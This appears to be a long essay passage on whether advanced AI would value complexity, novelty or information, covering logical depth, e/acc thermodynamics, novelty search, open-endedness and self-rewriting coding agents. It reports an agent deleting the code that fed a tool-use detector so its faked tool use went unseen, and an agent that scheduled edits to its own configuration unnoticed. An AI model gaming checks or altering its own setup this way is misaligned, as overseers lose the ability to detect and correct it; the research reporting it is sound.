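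In *Michael Wong on Information, Function, and the Origin of Life* (Preposterous Universe), an episode of his podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll says the proposal falls short of what people would normally call a law. The proposal seems close to true by definition. Selecting for a function means keeping the arrangements that perform it better. As performance improves, fewer of the possible arrangements can match it, so F falls and functional information rises.

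Whether functional information increases also depends on which function someone counts. Fish populations that live in dark caves for many generations often lose their eyes, so their functional information for seeing falls, though it may rise for living in caves. A factory that tests its paperclips and keeps the best designs increases functional information for holding paper. Even if the law is correct, a paperclip maker could therefore obey it without changing its goal.

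### Measures that exclude noise

A mind that valued complexity in general would need a measure that did not require choosing a function. Kolmogorov complexity is one such measure, but it is highest for noise. Logical depth and effective complexity are two attempts to avoid this problem.

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 as, roughly, the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it. A million 1s are shallow because a simple loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program contains the flips and copies them out. The digits of π are deeper because their program, though short, takes many steps to compute them. Bennett also showed that deep objects cannot arise quickly from shallow ones, which suits a measure meant for the products of evolution.

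The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined effective complexity as the length of a short description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and someone records a million flips. Describing the full record takes about 470,000 bits, but its only regularity is the coin's bias, which takes perhaps 20 bits to state. The record therefore has almost no effective complexity.

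| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million 1s | Low | Low | Low |
| A million fair coin flips | Very high | Low | Low |
| A million digits of π | Low | High | Low |
| An animal's genome | High | Probably high | Probably high |

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) examine sophistication, a measure closely related to effective complexity, and find that it almost never becomes large in physical systems. If a short program with some random steps is likely to produce an object, then the program describes most of the object's regularities. Such a program can produce a cup of coffee that has a simple starting state and simple laws of motion. If the same is true of the whole universe, its sophistication has stayed low throughout its history, even though galaxies and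 forests have formed. Limiting the programs' running time can avoid this problem, but the measured sophistication then depends on the limit.

They also doubt that running time is a good stand-in for complexity, since simple programs can draw very intricate patterns quickly. A deep object can also be dull. For example, a program could scramble a number a trillion times by a fixed rule, write down the result, and repeat until the results fill a million bits. If the rule has no shortcut, the shortest program for this file has to redo all the scrambling, so the file would be extremely deep, but it would look like noise to a reader.

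### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues studied how complexity changes as a closed system approaches equilibrium. They simulated a cup of coffee on a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles.

To estimate entropy, they compressed a picture of the whole grid with an ordinary program such as gzip and noted the file size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells and sorting the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed. They then compressed the blurred picture. Blurring removes the positions of individual particles but leaves large shapes, such as tendrils of cream.

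Entropy kept rising until the liquids had mixed. Complexity rose as tendrils formed, then fell as they dissolved into a uniform brown. The starting and final states are both simple to describe. Doubling the grid's width roughly quadrupled the maximum entropy, doubled the peak complexity, and quadrupled the time the system took to reach that peak.

In a second version, cream particles could share a cell and wandered independently of one another. Complexity seemed to rise and fall here too, but this turned out to be a side effect of sorting the cells into three groups. Small random differences near a boundary between groups looked like structure. When the team corrected for this, the bump almost vanished in the second version but remained in the first. They also proved that the independent particles never produce much complexity. With a large enough blur, a picture of a grid n cells wide after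 t steps almost certainly needs only about

log₂ n + log₂ t

bits, plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, this is about 27 bits plus the constant. For the first version they had only the simulations, and file sizes cannot prove that complexity is high, because a better compressor might always find a shorter description.

The universe seems to follow the same curve as the coffee, with complexity rising and then falling. It began as a smooth, hot plasma and now contains planets and stars. Physicists expect it to end as a thin, nearly uniform scattering of particles in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. The Earth is not a closed system. It takes in sunlight and radiates heat, so complexity here can keep growing while entropy increases elsewhere. But the past 14 billion years cover only the rising part of the universe's curve, so they are a poor basis for predicting that complexity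 will grow forever.

### Complexity as a value

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They propose that organized complexity, which they measure by logical depth, is good in itself. In their view, people should preserve it, increase it, and support whatever does either. A composer increases it by writing a symphony, a library preserves it by keeping the score, and a government supports it indirectly by funding libraries.

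This matches many judgements people already make. Killing a person destroys something that a very long history produced. The last members of a species deserve more care than members of a common one, because nobody could recover what would be lost. Similarly, the last copy of a book matters more than one copy among a hundred.

Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge several other awkward results. A strict reading of the theory seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They answer that equal rights fit best with democracy and hence with an efficient society, but this answer makes equality depend on its usefulness. They also accept that people should prefer totalitarian societies if these proved better at preserving and creating complexity, though they think democracies do better.

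It is also unclear how to add up complexity. If two identical books each have a depth of 10, the pair has a depth of about 10 when measured together, but 20 when measured separately and added. Someone could instead try to increase the complexity of the least complex things, or of only the most complex ones. Vidal and Delahaye describe five such policies without choosing among them, and note that the same choice arises in theories about happiness.

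Their measure, logical depth, is harder to defend. They cite Bitcoin's ledger as a record made valuable by its great logical depth. Computers produce it through vast numbers of calculations that are hard to repeat and have little other use. A machine seeking logical depth could fill its memory with scrambled numbers, which would take far less ingenuity than writing a novel.

### Effective accelerationism

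Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. In the movement's founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) appeal to dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter changes when an outside source of energy drives it. They take it to show that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They present life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this, and want to follow what they call the "will of the universe". They have no particular allegiance to biological life, and expect that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars.

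The physics behind this starts from a 1999 result by Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process in reverse:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS.

ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as the backward one. This helps explain why billiard balls slow down through friction and never speed up by drawing heat from the table. But this ratio compares a process with its own reversal rather than comparing different possible futures.

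England extended it to compare two possible end states. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through the four parts of his formula. Other things being equal, an end state is more likely if:

- it is closer to thermal equilibrium;
- the system could more easily go back from it to where it started;
- reaching it dissipates more work on average;
- the amount dissipated varies less from one path to another.

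Only the third part favours dissipation as such, and the others can outweigh it. The essay accepts England's mathematics but denies that it predicts ever more complex life. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat at about the same rate as a tree. Lifeless Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight. Predicting whether a planet will produce organisms still requires studying its chemistry. England's formula also assumes an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole does not appear to have.

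England himself wrote in a 2015 paper that his idea "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", partly because the reality is more complicated than his account. A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes the paper.

### From a trend to a goal

Even if complexity has risen by some good measure and will keep rising for a long time, this alone does not show that advanced minds will aim to increase it. Chaisson, who offers some of the best data for a trend, denies that it has any purpose or direction and describes the path from the Big Bang to humans as aimless. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could accept all his figures, use them to decide where to look for energy, and still have no reason to make fewer paperclips.

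The trend does not show what anyone ought to value, either. The LessWrong essay observes that infant death was also common in nature, and people did not feel obliged to accept it. It adds that the universe's preference can't be very strong if people can choose whether to go along with it, as nobody who falls out of an aeroplane can choose whether to obey gravity. A reader's comment on the e/acc notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients could feed younger organisms.

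Thermodynamics has inspired opposite moral advice. Vidal and Heylighen, in *Ethics and complexity*, list the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's work of 1912 among earlier attempts to base ethics on it. Vidal and Delahaye describe the central rule of that tradition as making the most of free energy and avoiding needless entropy. Jezos and bayeslord, by contrast, admire systems that produce entropy faster. Both sides can agree on all the physical facts, so those facts alone can't explain their disagreement.

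The accelerationists Jezos and bayeslord reply that more intelligent systems will be better at finding resources and will therefore become more common. Values that favour growth would spread with them, while societies that tried to stay the same would fall behind. This argument relies on selection and is much more plausible than the idea that the universe has a will. But predicting that certain values will become common does not give anyone a reason to adopt them. The argument also predicts growth, which may or may not increase complexity.

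They also argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its successors and stopped them from emerging. That is true, and it gives humans a reason to be glad this did not happen. It does not show that the earlier species would have gained anything by helping their successors, or that humans would gain by giving way to machines.

Vidal and Delahaye can avoid the problem of deriving values from facts because they mostly argue that their principle accounts for values people already hold. This is a respectable way to defend an ethical theory, but it helps less with a universal one. A paperclip-making AI does not share those values, and the principle would explain none of its goals.

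Complexity can also fall long before the end of the universe. Chaisson compares colliding galaxies to colliding trains, which leave wreckage rather than a better train. Defenders of the trend toward complexity can answer that such losses are local, and Jezos and bayeslord want civilization to spread beyond the solar system partly to reach new sources of energy. If they are right, the peak of complexity may be very far off. But the general trend doesn't protect any particular forest or city, because total complexity can rise even as one disappears.

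### Values from self-maintenance

Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he traces values to the needs of organisms rather than to a cosmic trend. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. It needs a steady supply of food and energy, and it dies if the process stops. A river also depends on a flow, but it does nothing to refill itself in a drought, while an animal looks for water and a plant sends its roots deeper. Natural selection kept the organisms that acted to meet their needs, and their values are the result. Rivers and flames dissipate energy without valuing anything, so his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that thermodynamics alone points toward intelligence and its goals.

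Language models do not maintain themselves in this way, so he thinks they lack the drives of organisms. If the power failed, a model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. People have selected these systems for being useful, so he expects them to flatter their users rather than compete with them. He thinks people who fear that these systems will want power confuse human-like reasoning with human-like ambition.

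He also doubts that a capable AI could pursue only paperclips. A language model chooses steps that are plausible given human writing, and using people as raw material is not a plausible step in planning a paperclip factory. A machine that instead tried to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would face the frame problem, because it would have to consider earthquakes, rust, termites, software bugs and so on. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves.

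Heylighen's chess example partly weakens his argument. Chess programs have a single goal, and they beat people by searching a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences, using good estimates of which positions are promising. The real world is far more open than chess, as Heylighen says, but a paperclip maker would need only a better plan than its rivals had, not a perfect one.

His claim about plausible steps also fits some training methods better than others. He describes reinforcement learning as a kind of selection that strengthens successful responses. A system trained mostly on whether it finishes its tasks could therefore learn steps that rarely appear in human writing. It could also protect itself without an evolved fear of death, since by Bostrom's argument staying in operation helps with almost any task.

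Heylighen thinks that AI could become dangerous if programs copied themselves without human help. If the copies varied and some spread faster than others, selection could give them drives of their own, and they might compete with people for electricity. Their values would then favour whatever helped them spread. This need not be complexity, since a computer virus can be very short and tapeworms have lost the guts their ancestors had.

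## Novelty search and open-endedness

Natural selection can make organisms simpler, as it did with tapeworms, because it favours whatever helps them reproduce. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, introduced novelty search, which selects for new behaviour instead. Lehman and Stanley expect this kind of search to reach complex behaviour eventually, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. They also claim that the best way to reach an ambitious goal may be to stop aiming at it. If that is also true of minds, an AI designed to make paperclips might be better at it if it valued novelty instead of paperclips.

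### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, begin with a population of small neural networks, each of which controls a simulated robot. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It lets each robot act and describes the robot's behaviour by a few numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. It scores the robot by how far those numbers are from the most similar ones in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots.
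3. It adds the robot to the archive if the score is high enough.
4. It breeds the highest scorers, with random changes to their networks.

The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

If k is 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbours are 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. The second robot is more likely to have offspring, even if it stopped farther from its designer's goal. The archive keeps old behaviour from counting as new once every robot has abandoned it, which makes the population less likely to return to it.

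### Results in deceptive mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewards robots for stopping near the goal tends to fill these dead ends with robots, because the way out leads away from the goal at first. They ran each kind of search 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 robot attempts per run.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Medium maze: average evaluations needed | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
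|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | Not given | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress toward the goal was no better than selecting robots at random. The novelty searches that solved the maze took an average of 35,109 evaluations. Novelty search also did better than a search that rewarded distance at teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Its best robots walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for the distance-based search.

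Later work supports the maze results. In the hardest maze tested in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), objective-driven search failed in all 100 runs, novelty search succeeded in 48, and surprise search, which rewards departures from predicted behaviour, succeeded in 67.

These results show that a particular objective can mislead a search, but a different objective might not. For example, rewarding robots for having a short route left through the corridors would remove the trap, though the designer would need a map. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports competitive results in the same mazes using an objective that produces novel behaviour as a by-product. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". They suggest using it to find rough solutions and using an objective to refine them.

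### Choices hidden in "no objective"

A search without an objective still depends on what its designer counts as different. In a task that required reaching a place, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped. They chose how to measure the distance between two behaviours and checked whether each robot had reached the goal to know when to end the search. For some tasks, they also suggest letting only robots that meet a minimum standard breed.

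Novelty search still worked after some changes to how each robot was described. It succeeded when the description included 200 of the robot's positions from each attempt. It took about three times as long when the maze was divided into only 16 squares and all robots in a square were treated as alike. But when each robot was described only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of a wall could then count as the same, so the search missed useful intermediate steps.

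A poor description of behaviour can also reward trivial variations. Suppose the designer recorded only how far each robot turned. A robot that spun in place 100 times would differ from one that spun 101 times, and the archive could fill with robots that never left the start. If the designer recorded where each robot stopped instead, these would all count as one behaviour.

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could reach new places just by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective-driven search in 2. Even in a closed maze, novelty search could keep producing robots forever that stop at slightly different points, which Lehman and Stanley admit would not impress a human observer. Similarly, a machine that valued novelty could keep making paperclips, each bent at a slightly different angle.

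### Novelty that an observer can learn from

One way to exclude trivial variations is to require that an observer keep learning from what a system produces. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness this way. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's error in predicting the system's Tth product after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both:

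- **novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
- **learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is an average over the system's randomness. Suppose an engineer studies a program that designs aircraft. After seeing 10 designs, she predicts the 100th with an error of 8 and the 500th with an error of 12, so the designs are becoming more novel to her. If she studies 50 designs, her error on the 100th falls to 5, so she is also learning.

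A television showing static fails this test, because an observer who has learned the odds of each pattern finds nothing new in it. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help an observer predict the next one. The spinning robots would fail too once an observer could predict that the next one would turn a little more.

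The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse could not learn from the aircraft designs, and an alien with far better engineering might find nothing new in them. The observer's measure of error also determines which features count, so it replaces a definition of "interesting". Hughes and colleagues require observers to fix this measure before they know anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's products, invent its own, and call the system open-ended.

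Open-ended systems can also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks and stopped showing much new ability after about a month. According to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, even evolutionary programs built for creative variety soon run out of new things to find.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, since it has to keep finding solutions that people could not predict but can learn from. This claim concerns what the AI produces, not what it wants, so an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could satisfy their definition of open-endedness by continually inventing factories that people found surprising but intelligible.

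### Language models as judges of interest

Some researchers use a language model to judge what is interesting instead of writing a formula for it. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used this approach to choose training tasks for agents in *Crafter*, a simplified version of *Minecraft*. They combined 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed.

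One version of their program favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. A second version also asked the language model GPT-3 which tasks people would find interesting, and made the agent 1,000 times less likely to practise the others. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
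|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's judgement was clearly useful, and almost as good as that of an ideal filter the researchers built. But they had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and they gave GPT-3 examples and told it to help the agent learn "interestingly different skills". The agent was rewarded for completing its assigned task, whether or not the task was interesting. OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model invent tasks and compares each one with the most similar tasks in an archive to decide whether to keep it.

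These systems learn their standards of interestingness from human writing. They show that a machine can predict what people find interesting, which is useful for directing a search, but not that a machine with a different history would develop the same standards.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and usually picks a parent that has a high test score and few offspring. The parent analyzes its own test results and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent then takes the test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

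After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents changed only the tools and procedures around a language model. Versions of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents. These results are good evidence for keeping imperfect solutions that might lead to better ones, but weaker evidence for doing without objectives, because the test scores still guided the search and the system had no measure of novelty.

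The team also used the system to stop a language model from pretending to have used software tools. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The model still pretended to have used tools, but the detector could no longer identify when it did.

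Researchers have since extended the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by scoring whole family lines of agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. When agents had to predict which research papers conferences had accepted, the typical score rose from 0 to 0.71, but it stayed at 0 without an archive. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format. The improved procedure also transferred to a new task, grading mathematics solutions, where it produced agents that scored 0.63 after 50 rounds.

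*Hyperagents* kept the tasks and tests fixed, and its main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The agents could change how they improved, but not the criteria for improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) nevertheless describes such systems as "fully open-ended".

### What the search rewards and what the agent wants

Lehman and Stanley draw much broader conclusions from their work. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) argues that great discoveries often do not come from pursuing an objective, points out that evolution, technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal, and ends with the advice that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human achievement and doubt that setting objectives helps much with anything more ambitious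 than improving a golf swing.

A field can lack a common goal even if each person in it has their own. Many mathematicians spend years on a particular problem, and their different aims give the field its variety. The advice is also meant for people who still want to reach their goals. A paperclip maker could follow it and still value only paperclips, by running a novelty search over factory designs, testing how many paperclips each one made, and building the best. Lehman and Stanley did much the same when they checked whether each robot had reached the end of the maze.

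The robots are poor evidence that selecting for novelty produces a love of novelty. Successful robots typically drove straight through the maze, and none of the robots ever received the novelty score, which only determined which of them had offspring. Similarly, breeding dogs for unusual coats doesn't make the dogs care about coats.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what a designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but people also pursue love, justice and knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues think most of what is morally valuable came from this mismatch, so they suggest it might even be desirable for AI agents to outgrow the rewards that shaped them. But they also find strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, so an agent that outgrew its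 rewards could end up with goals that people would find worthless. Their argument gives no reason to expect such an agent to pursue novelty in particular.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues worry mainly that the freedom that makes a search creative also makes it hard to control. They compare a society whose scientists study and publish whatever they like with one whose government decides what they may study and share. The free society probably discovers more, including better weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the benefits without the dangers.

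Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that the definition of open-endedness implies a safety problem. If an observer stops learning at any point, some later product of the system will always be harder to predict, so a safety check on current products may not hold for later ones. They also warn that an agent's values may drift as it changes, and that it may become impossible to trace where a behaviour came from. In one case they cite, an agent running on the OpenClaw software set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and the user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

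That agent was not seeking novelty, and Sheth and colleagues present such cases only as precursors. Products that are hard to predict are not necessarily harmful. But Sheth and colleagues' argument means that people would have to keep studying an open-ended system for as long as it ran. Hughes and colleagues add that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. It could still be open-ended for a machine with a better memory, so a machine that valued open-endedness by its own standards would have no reason to slow down for people.

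## Whether informational goals stay the same when the world model changes

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, so a system can be endlessly novel to one observer and dull to another. An agent that replaces its world model becomes a different observer, and its view of what is worth learning may change. This is a problem for the argument, built on Tegmark's premises, that goals will drift toward informational quantities because those keep their meaning when an agent's understanding of physics changes.

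A goal could keep its meaning in three senses when the world model changes. It could stay defined, so that the agent can still score its options. The same options could still score highest. Or so few other goals could stay defined that an agent looking for a durable one would have to pick this one. A goal can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. When someone moves to a new town, the instruction "go to the nearest bakery" stays defined but leads to a different shop, and "go to the nearest dentist" stays defined too.

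### Changes of units

Even the mildest change of model, which relabels things without adding or removing any, can change what an entropy-seeking agent prefers. A quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length L has an entropy of log₂ L bits. If a marble is equally likely to be anywhere along a shelf 1 metre long, its position has an entropy of 0 bits when measured in metres and 9.97 bits when measured in millimetres, because the shelf is then 1,000 units long. Suppose the agent can either look for the marble or listen for a bell that is equally likely to ring at any moment in the next 8 seconds. The time of the ring, measured in seconds, has an entropy of 3 bits, so the agent would choose the bell if it measured length in metres and the marble if it used millimetres.

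Mutual information avoids this problem. It is the average of

log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the joint probability density of two quantities and p(x) and p(y) are their separate densities. Switching x to millimetres divides p(x, y) by 1,000, but it also divides p(x) by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. *Estimating Mutual Information* proves this for any smooth, reversible relabelling, including one that stretches some parts of the shelf more than others. Information gain and empowerment are safe for the same reason, since one compares two densities and the other is a maximum of mutual information.

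A real agent has to estimate these averages from a finite number of observations. One common method sorts the observations into bins, but *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) notes that the choice of bins affects the answer and that it is unclear which choice is least biased. In *Estimating Mutual Information*, two methods put the mutual information between the activity of two genes at about 0.9 and 0.7, both below a lower bound of 1.1 estimated from the correlation between the genes' activity. Two agents with the same data and goal could therefore disagree about which option was better.

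The proof also requires the relabelling to be reversible, like converting metres to millimetres. But a better theory usually draws distinctions that the old one lacked, and these can't be derived from the old descriptions.

### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity has a guarantee of its own, called the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x in two general-purpose programming languages, U and V. Then

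|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c is the same for every x. To prove this, write an interpreter in U that can run any V program. The interpreter followed by the shortest V program for x is then a U program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, for which a single constant limits the difference for every string.

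The theorem implies that changing the language cannot reverse a large difference in complexity. If c is 500 bits, the change can alter the gap between two objects by at most 1,000 bits. A novel that is 100,000 bits more complex than another will remain more complex, but the ranking of two poems that differ by 300 bits might reverse. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

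But the theorem also applies to unreasonable languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes building one by adding to an ordinary language a very short command that prints one chosen string. A particular sequence of a million coin flips could then have a program only a few bits long. The theorem still holds, with c at about a million. An agent that valued complexity would therefore need some reason to prefer one language to another, and it would not find one in its physics.

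### A prior that stops an agent from exploring

The choice of language can matter much more for an agent that acts. AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and the language determines which hypotheses are simpler. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can permanently stop AIXI from exploring, so no invariance theorem can hold for its behaviour.

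Leike and Hutter start with any routine that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. They then construct a language that gives most of the weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but that the agent will never receive any reward again once it deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior. An agent that always follows the routine never sees any evidence against the hypothesis.

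Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers the threat about 99 percent likely. It then expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, since that is the probability that the threat is empty. If it expects an average reward of 0.02 from the routine, it will stick to it, even though another routine might yield 0.9. The language that produces this belief need not look very strange, since a program in the original language needs at most 7 extra bits to run in the new one. Translating in the other direction, however, takes enough bits to describe the routine.

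These results are about agents that seek reward. A knowledge-seeking agent with a similar prior would probably escape eventually. It might follow the routine for a while to avoid being stuck with a single observation, from which it would learn nothing. But once it had learned all it could from the routine, it could expect to gain about 0.08 bits by finding out whether the 99 percent threat was real, and it would have nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component similar to knowledge-seeking to AIXI.

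Even so, the prior would determine what the agent studied first and how long it waited before trying anything else. Nobody has found a language that is clearly the right one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined machines turning into one another at random, with changes more likely when the interpreters were shorter, but found that the process has no distribution to settle on. Genewein and colleagues think the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training predictors on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That may work for engineers, who already have views about what is interesting, but an agent can't use it to decide what should interest it.

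### A better model that changes the ranking

Suppose an information-seeking agent can spend a season either at a pond or in a cave. At the pond, a frog croaks on some nights. The agent's model doesn't distinguish between nights and treats the croaking as a fair coin flip, so the agent has nothing to learn there. The agent chooses the cave, where a spring lies behind one of four equally likely walls and it could learn 2 bits by finding out which.

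The agent then adopts a finer model, in which nights can be warm or cold, wet or dry, and windy or still. The new model has eight equally common kinds of night, and the kind of night determines whether the frog croaks. Since the frog croaks half the time, it must croak on four of the eight kinds, and there are 70 ways to pick four. If all 70 are equally likely, the agent could learn log₂ 70 = 6.13 bits at the pond, so it should go there instead.

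| | Pond | Cave |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Finer model | 6.13 bits | 2 bits |

The frog has not changed, and in both models it croaks on half of all nights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the same effect in programs that sort data into classes. If two classes overlap when the program measures only one feature, the overlap looks like noise. Adding a second feature can separate the classes completely, but the program then has more to learn. They conclude that learnable and unlearnable uncertainty "should not be seen as absolute notions".

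The list of hypotheses affects what a program can still learn, even when the observations stay the same. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, a program receives some points labeled as inside an unknown rectangle and others labeled as outside. If the rectangle must be upright, the labels can be enough to prove that a particular new point lies inside, but if the rectangle may be tilted, the same labels leave that point uncertain, so checking it would provide new information.

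Aslanides simulated agents with two different lists of hypotheses in the same maze, where a single square dispensed rewards. An agent with the first list was unsure only where the dispenser was. There were at most 100 possible squares, so it could learn at most 6.64 bits. In the second list, each square might be a dispenser, independently of the rest, so an agent that found one learned nothing about the other squares. A reward-seeking agent with the second list kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. A knowledge-seeking agent with that list still had something to learn after 200 steps, long after it had visited every square it could reach.

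When an agent's world model changes, an informational goal can start to reward different things even though its wording stays the same. The information seeker now gives 6.13 bits to a season at the pond that it would previously have scored at zero, even if it hears the same croaks. A defender of informational goals could reply that every agent changes its plans when it learns something, as a paperclip maker does when it hears of a better source of wire. But the paperclip maker still counts the same boxes of paperclips as success, and it will continue to do so after its goal is reworded to fit a new world model, provided the translation is good.

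The best answer is to include every computable hypothesis from the start, as the ideal knowledge-seeking agents do. A rule connecting frogs to the weather would already be on the list, so the agent would never replace its model. It would only adjust the weights on its hypotheses, and its goal would stay the same. But the initial weights would still depend on the choice of language, and nobody can build such an agent. Any agent we can build has to work with a much shorter list and sometimes extend it, which brings back the problem of the pond.

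### What else an agent has to choose

Information gain also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In the finer model, the agent would gain 1 bit from the first night at the pond, but a single scan of the cave might reveal the spring and provide 2 bits. An agent that plans only one observation ahead would therefore still choose the cave. Leike and Hutter's formula for information-seeking counts nothing after a specified lifetime. Genewein and colleagues say that there is no uniquely best way to weigh the near future against the distant future in tasks that never end.

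Empowerment can also rank the same options differently depending on how many steps ahead the robot looks. Suppose a robot can enter either a room with four doors that each lead to an empty closet, or a room with two doors that each lead to a hall with eight more exits. All the doors lock behind it. One step ahead, the first room gives 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives 1 bit. Two steps ahead, the first still gives 2 bits, but the second gives log₂ 16 = 4.

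Empowerment also depends on which states the agent tells apart. If the agent models a dial as either on or off, the dial gives it 1 bit, less than the 2.32 bits available on open floor. If it adopts a better model in which the dial has 64 settings, the dial gives it 6 bits. An agent that wanted empowerment for its own sake might then leave the open floor and stay beside the dial, even though the dial itself has not changed.

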